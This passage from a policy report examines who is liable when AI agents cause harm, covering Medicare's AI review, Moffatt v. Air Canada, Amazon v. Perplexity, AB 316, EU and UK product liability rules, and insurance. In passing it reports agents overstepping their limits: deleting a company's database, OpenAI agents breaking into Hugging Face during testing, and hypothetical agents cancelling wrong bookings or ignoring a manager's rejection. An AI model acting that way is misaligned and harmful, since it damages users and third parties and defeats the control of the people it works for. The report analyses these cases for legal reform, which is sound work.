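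It is harder to tell how many patients the trial has harmed. Cohen's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026), written for EFF, says the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. Terzo's *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (2026) reports 5,944 denials and a wait of 83 days. But a count of denials doesn't show how many were wrong, and Hanson notes that the CMS letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, published by Sen. Cantwell's office, includes a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, in which procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. Much of that delay might have occurred with human reviewers too, because most of these procedures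 hadn't needed approval before.

In a June letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for more useful figures, such as the number of approvals, denials and dismissals in each state, the waiting times and the appeal rate. To judge accuracy, outsiders would also need independent doctors to review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031, although the temporary law that funds it expires on 11 December 2026 and a House committee has voted to ban the programme.

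### Government agents that take steps themselves

Ukraine uses an AI agent for a safer task. In September 2025 it added Diia.AI to its online portal for public services. When a user asks in a chat for a certificate of income, the agent orders it from state records instead of directing the user to a form. The user has to log in, which establishes whose records the agent may request. The user can also read the certificate before giving it to a bank. A mistake could still cause trouble, but the agent acts at the person's request and doesn't take money from them.

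In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that all its staff could use AI agents that plan and carry out tasks with several steps, including work on product reviews and inspections. Staff can choose whether to use them. The agents run in a secure government cloud, and the models don't learn from what staff enter or from the confidential files that companies submit. These measures protect the data but don't check whether the agents' work is correct. The announcement mentions human oversight but doesn't specify which steps a person has to approve.

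If an agency let such agents decide benefit cases, a systematic error might be harder to repair than Robodebt's. Robodebt used the same faulty method on everyone, so once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search for the debts that relied on it and refund about 381,000 people. An agent can take different steps in similar cases, so if one person won an appeal, the agency would need a detailed record of every other case to find out who else the agent had treated the same way.

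## Who is liable when an AI agent's action causes harm?

Payments, cars, prescriptions and benefits have their own rules about who pays for a mistake, but most agents work outside those fields. If a shop's agent cancels the wrong order, or a programmer's agent deletes a client's files, the person harmed has to rely on general law, mainly contract, negligence, consumer protection and product liability. Courts and regulators have begun to apply that law to agents. They largely agree that the defendant has to be a person or company, not the software, but it is much less clear which person or company.

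### An airline's chatbot and a shopping agent

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could travel first and claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to a page with Air Canada's policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

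In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts. The facts were easy to establish because Moffatt had a screenshot of the chat, which the tribunal could compare with the airline's policy.

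A German court reached a similar result in 2026. Techdirt reports that the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries. The summaries had linked the publishers to scams. Because that link appeared in none of the cited sources, the court treated the claims as Google's own content.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is a dispute over an AI assistant's actions rather than a wrong answer. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon objects to this, even though the customer wants it. In March 2026, a federal court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out that order on 4 August.

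The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court read "whoever" as referring to a person and regarded Perplexity's assistant as a tool. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. On that evidence, the court concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under California's hacking law failed for the same reason.

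In 2016, the same appeals court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had given permission. That ruling seemed to favour Amazon, but Power had connected to Facebook from its own computers, and the panel in Amazon's case found that the ruling didn't fit Perplexity's arrangement well. The judges also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

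Amazon can still set conditions in its terms of service, and breaking them could be a breach of contract, since the court did not decide that a customer's permission overrides a website's rules. The ruling may also expose customers to more liability. If the customer is the one accessing the site, the customer is the obvious person to blame when an agent accesses something it shouldn't. Techdirt points out in a commentary on the ruling that the difficult part is working out which person is responsible.

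If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, there may be no person who "intentionally" accessed it. Zweifel-Keegan similarly suggests in *A view from DC* that consumer protection law covers what autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may cover less of it.

The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the lower court, alleging that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what Perplexity told the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The ruling relied on a description of how those servers work, so their records could change the outcome.

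### Can a company blame the agent?

California has largely ruled out Air Canada's argument. Under its law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

AB 316 removes the defence that an AI agent acted by itself, but it doesn't create a new right to compensation. The person suing still has to prove, for example, that the company was careless. The company can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. The argument that nobody could have foreseen the harm will sometimes sound very much like the defence that AB 316 removes.

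In the UK, the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents. They had already rejected autonomy as an excuse in their March paper; according to one summary, no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. On 16 November, DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers on what the regulators expect of firms that sell personal agents.

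The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance itself is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but businesses must still follow the law it explains.

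If AI agents are treated like employees, a company might try to avoid liability by arguing that its agent had gone far beyond its task, since an English employer generally isn't liable for employees' actions that aren't closely connected with their jobs. The CMA seems unlikely to accept this argument, because its guidance says, "Ultimately, you will be responsible if an AI agent does something illegal".

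The data protection regulator, the ICO, has taken the same position. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, describes the ICO's October announcement as a strong warning. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, quotes an ICO director saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about incidents in their agent tests, but Neely stresses that these were enquiries and that the ICO had not found anyone in breach.

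US regulators are moving in a similar direction. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that two years earlier Ferguson had opposed penalising Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. The two positions are compatible because any deception with Rytr's tool would have been by its customers, whereas a company that deploys an agent is using the tool itself.

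### When an agent signs a contract

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy 100 chairs and it orders 1,000. The supplier's software accepts the order, and nobody at either company reads it.

In the United States, an agreement made by software can be a binding contract. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act also prevents courts from rejecting a contract just because software made it, as long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

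That condition leaves the main question open, because E-SIGN doesn't specify when an action is attributable to someone. In 1999, UETA's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool and its user as generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the law if that happened.

A human buyer who orders 1,000 chairs without authority doesn't normally bind the company, unless the company gave the supplier reason to believe the buyer had that authority. But if an AI agent is only a tool, the company is in the same position as if a manager had typed an extra zero. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in Perplexity's case suggests that American courts will prefer to treat AI agents as tools. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of the US law on people who act for others, also treats a program as incapable of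 being an agent in the legal sense.

UETA lets a person cancel certain mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's software, if it gave them no chance to correct the error. This helps a customer who types the wrong quantity into a shop's automated system, but probably not a company whose own agent makes the mistake. The company would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps mainly if the supplier had reason to know about the error or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. An order for ten times the usual number of chairs might have alerted someone at the supplier, but nobody there saw it.

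Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Because of a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to do so. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, and found that he had not known of one. His knowledge mattered because the program would always respond to the same input in the same way. An agent based on a language model chooses quantities and prices as it goes, so there may be no programmer whose knowledge could settle the question.

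### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The developer can also be liable for defects caused by its later updates.

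Proving a defect in an AI system is difficult for someone who has never seen inside it, and the Directive makes this easier in two ways. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

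- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

In the last situation the court can presume the causal link as well. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

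These rules work less well if the agent kept no log. A company can't disclose a record that doesn't exist, so the first presumption may not apply. The second can apply if a product lacks logging that the law requires, according to the Directive's preamble. But the AI Act's logging duty doesn't begin until December 2027 at the earliest, and most agents will never come under it. People harmed by those agents would have to show an obvious malfunction or rely on the presumption for technical complexity.

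The Directive also doesn't cover many of the mistakes agents make. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for business, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. PocketOS, as a company, couldn't have claimed under a law like this for its deleted database. Purely financial losses, such as a missing refund or the cost of 900 unwanted chairs, aren't covered. A shop or hotel that uses another company's agent doesn't count as a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the product.

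In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped people sue careless deployers of AI as well as its makers. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. Claims against careless deployers therefore still depend on each member state's national law.

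The UK may follow the EU's approach to products. Its present law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, focuses on damage caused by physical goods. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, provisionally proposed extending strict liability to software and AI systems. The Commission's *Product liability* also proposes compensation for destroyed or corrupted data, and a presumption that a product is defective where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the government plans a further consultation next year on who should be liable for such breaches.

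### Four companies and no log

Suppose a guest asks a hotel's AI agent to cancel one room, and it cancels all twenty rooms for a wedding party. The hotel resells them before anyone notices. A software company built the agent using another developer's model, and the agent works through a reservation system owned by a different company. The mistake could have several causes.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Record that would show it |
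|---|---|---|
| The model misread a clear request | The model's developer | The exact text the model received, and its reply |
| A manager rejected the cancellation, but the agent's software ignored the decision | The agent's builder | The manager's decision, and the action it applied to |
| The agent had permission to cancel group bookings without asking anyone | The hotel | The agent's permissions on that day |
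| The guest gave the booking number for the whole group | The guest | The guest's original message |
| The agent asked to cancel one room, and the reservation system cancelled twenty | The provider of the reservation system | The request the system received, and the change it made |

When several parties build and run an AI agent, it can be hard to tell which of them is responsible for harm it causes. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) calls this the "many hands problem". It expects model developers to provide monitoring and emergency controls, agent builders to adapt them to the setting, and deployers to monitor the agent while it runs. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, the DRCF says responsibility becomes harder to trace when agents from several companies interact and one error causes others.

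The wedding couple can claim from the hotel, whatever happened inside its software, because it had a contract with them and failed to provide the rooms. The hotel then has to work out which supplier was at fault, and its contracts with suppliers may limit what it can recover. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that AI developers have far too much freedom to use such contracts to pass liability to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent the harm.

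A person with no contract is in a weaker position. If the agent also emails the guests' home addresses to a stranger and one guest sues for negligence, that guest has to prove that a particular defendant was careless. Without the records in the last column, each company can plausibly blame another, and the guest may lose even though at least one of them was probably at fault.

US federal courts can penalise a party that failed to preserve electronic records when it should have expected a lawsuit. If the party meant to keep them from its opponent, the court can presume that the records were unfavourable. But this rule applies only to records that once existed. A company that never logged its agent's approvals has nothing to preserve, so the rule gives it little reason to start logging them.

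Courts occasionally shift the burden of proof to defendants. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't say who caused it. The California Supreme Court required the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain what happened. Someone harmed by an agent whose work nobody can reconstruct is in a similar position. But the companies behind an agent may never have dealt with that person, so a court might not extend the principle to all of them.

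Only 26% of 300 business leaders surveyed by Arkose Labs were very confident that they could prove an AI agent had caused an incident, according to *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026). In the same survey, 97% expected a serious security or fraud incident involving agents within a year. Arkose sells bot protection, so it has an interest in alarming results.

It can be hard to identify an agent's owner. Arkose reported that when agents visited websites, 97.7% of the visits it considered legitimate carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. If such an agent damages a website, the site's operator may not know whom to sue.

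### Should a company pay only if it was careless?

Under fault-based liability, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so it has a reason to narrow an agent's permissions and check the effects of the agent's actions. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand set out a well-known test of reasonable care, which compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent.

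Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each year of causing outsiders a loss of €500,000. An approval step would cost €20,000 a year and cut the chance to 2%. The expected saving is:

(0.10 − 0.02) × €500,000 = €40,000

The step saves twice what it costs, so reasonable care requires it. A company that adopts it has met that standard and owes nothing if the loss happens anyway. Outsiders then bear the remaining expected loss of €10,000 a year (0.02 × €500,000).

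The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that this arrangement gives a careful company no reason to ask whether it should be doing the activity at all. If the agent saves the company €25,000 a year, the company is €5,000 better off after paying for the approval step, while outsiders lose €10,000 on average. The company will keep using the agent even though the overall result is a net loss.

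Strict liability corrects this by making the company pay even if it was careful. The company would then owe an average of €10,000 a year in compensation, lose money on the agent, and either give it up or find a safer one. The victim also doesn't have to show that the approval step was worth its cost, which only the company has the figures to calculate.

Critics object that strict liability could discourage useful agents, because a company would pay for all the harm its agent does but collect only part of the benefit. One expensive mistake might lead a charity to shut down an agent that helps thousands of people claim benefits. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by limiting the kinds of harm covered, as the EU has done, and by reducing compensation for victims who were partly to blame. The objection also has a good answer in employment law, which already makes employers pay for wrongs that their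 employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If companies didn't have to pay when an agent made the same mistakes, the law would reward them for replacing people with software.

Comparing an agent to an employee doesn't fully justify strict liability, because an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong. A court could apply the same condition to an agent by asking whether a careful person in that job would have acted as the agent did. The company would then pay if its agent deleted a client's files without checking, but not if the agent made a reasonable choice that turned out badly.

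Another proposal places liability on whoever controls what the agent may do. Brinsa argues that responsibility should follow the people who wrote the agent's instructions, gave it authority and controlled the evidence. One advantage is that a list of permissions is much easier to produce in court than proof of carelessness. Another is that it gives whoever sets the permissions a reason to keep them narrow, which is one of the most reliable precautions.

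But several companies often share control over permissions, or one has control in name only. At PocketOS, Crane created the token that the agent used, while Railway had designed the process that made it hard to see how powerful the token was. A small firm may have to accept whatever permissions a product offers. The parliamentary committee's complaint applies here too, since a rule based only on who clicked "allow" would favour developers over their customers. Supporters can reply that a company that offers only all-powerful tokens also controls the permissions and should share the liability. That is fairer, but it brings back the argument over how to divide liability, which the rule was supposed to avoid. It also doesn't settle who is liable when an agent cancels the wrong booking while staying within sensible permissions.

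When an agent harms outsiders who never agreed to deal with it, the deployer should probably pay them first and then recover the money from any supplier at fault. The deployer chose to use the agent and can insist on proper logs when buying it. Insurers of self-driving cars in the UK will have a similar role. But this arrangement is fair to a small deployer only if a large supplier can't use its standard terms to cancel the deployer's claim.

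### California's lawsuit and the bills in Congress

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

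OpenAI developed and ran the agents, so there is less room than usual to argue over which company was responsible. The case is therefore more likely to test what a developer should have foreseen. If AB 316 applies to the state's claims, OpenAI can't argue that its agents acted autonomously. It can still argue that it had no reason to expect the attack, and its own safety tests from before July would then be important evidence.

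A draft federal law would make that argument less useful. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This goes further than AB 316, which only removes a defence. It would also help fill the gap in the hacking law when nobody intended a break-in. However, it places liability on developers, so a third party harmed because a deployer gave an agent excessive permissions might sue the wrong company. A business whose own agent deletes its data might not count as a third party.

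The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. But on 30 September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Another draft, the AI AGENT Act, concerns the relationship between an agent and its own user. A June summary from Senator Warner's office (2026) says that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has to put another person's interests first. Under a duty like this, a shopping agent's provider could be liable for steering customers towards shops that pay it commission, even if every purchase was within the customer's limits.

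### Will insurance cover it?

Whoever is liable may find that ordinary insurance doesn't cover the loss. A general business liability policy typically covers injury and property damage, so it may not pay for a wrong refund or an unwanted contract. A cyber policy that covers break-ins might not cover an agent that used the company's own valid credentials. Coverage depends largely on the policy's wording, which insurers mostly wrote with human mistakes and outside attackers in mind.

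Some insurers have started to explicitly exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer can add them to a general liability policy to avoid paying for injury or damage arising from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own at the time.

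Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures. In 2025, Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market that pay when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard. Insurers that require narrow permissions and good logs before providing cover could influence companies sooner than courts could, but they would have to set their standards by predicting losses they have little experience of.

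Insurers are particularly worried about many claims arriving at once. One employee's mistake usually affects one employer, but a faulty update to a popular model could cause the same wrong action at thousands of companies on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a very large loss at a single company, but not thousands of losses at once from one AI provider's mistake.
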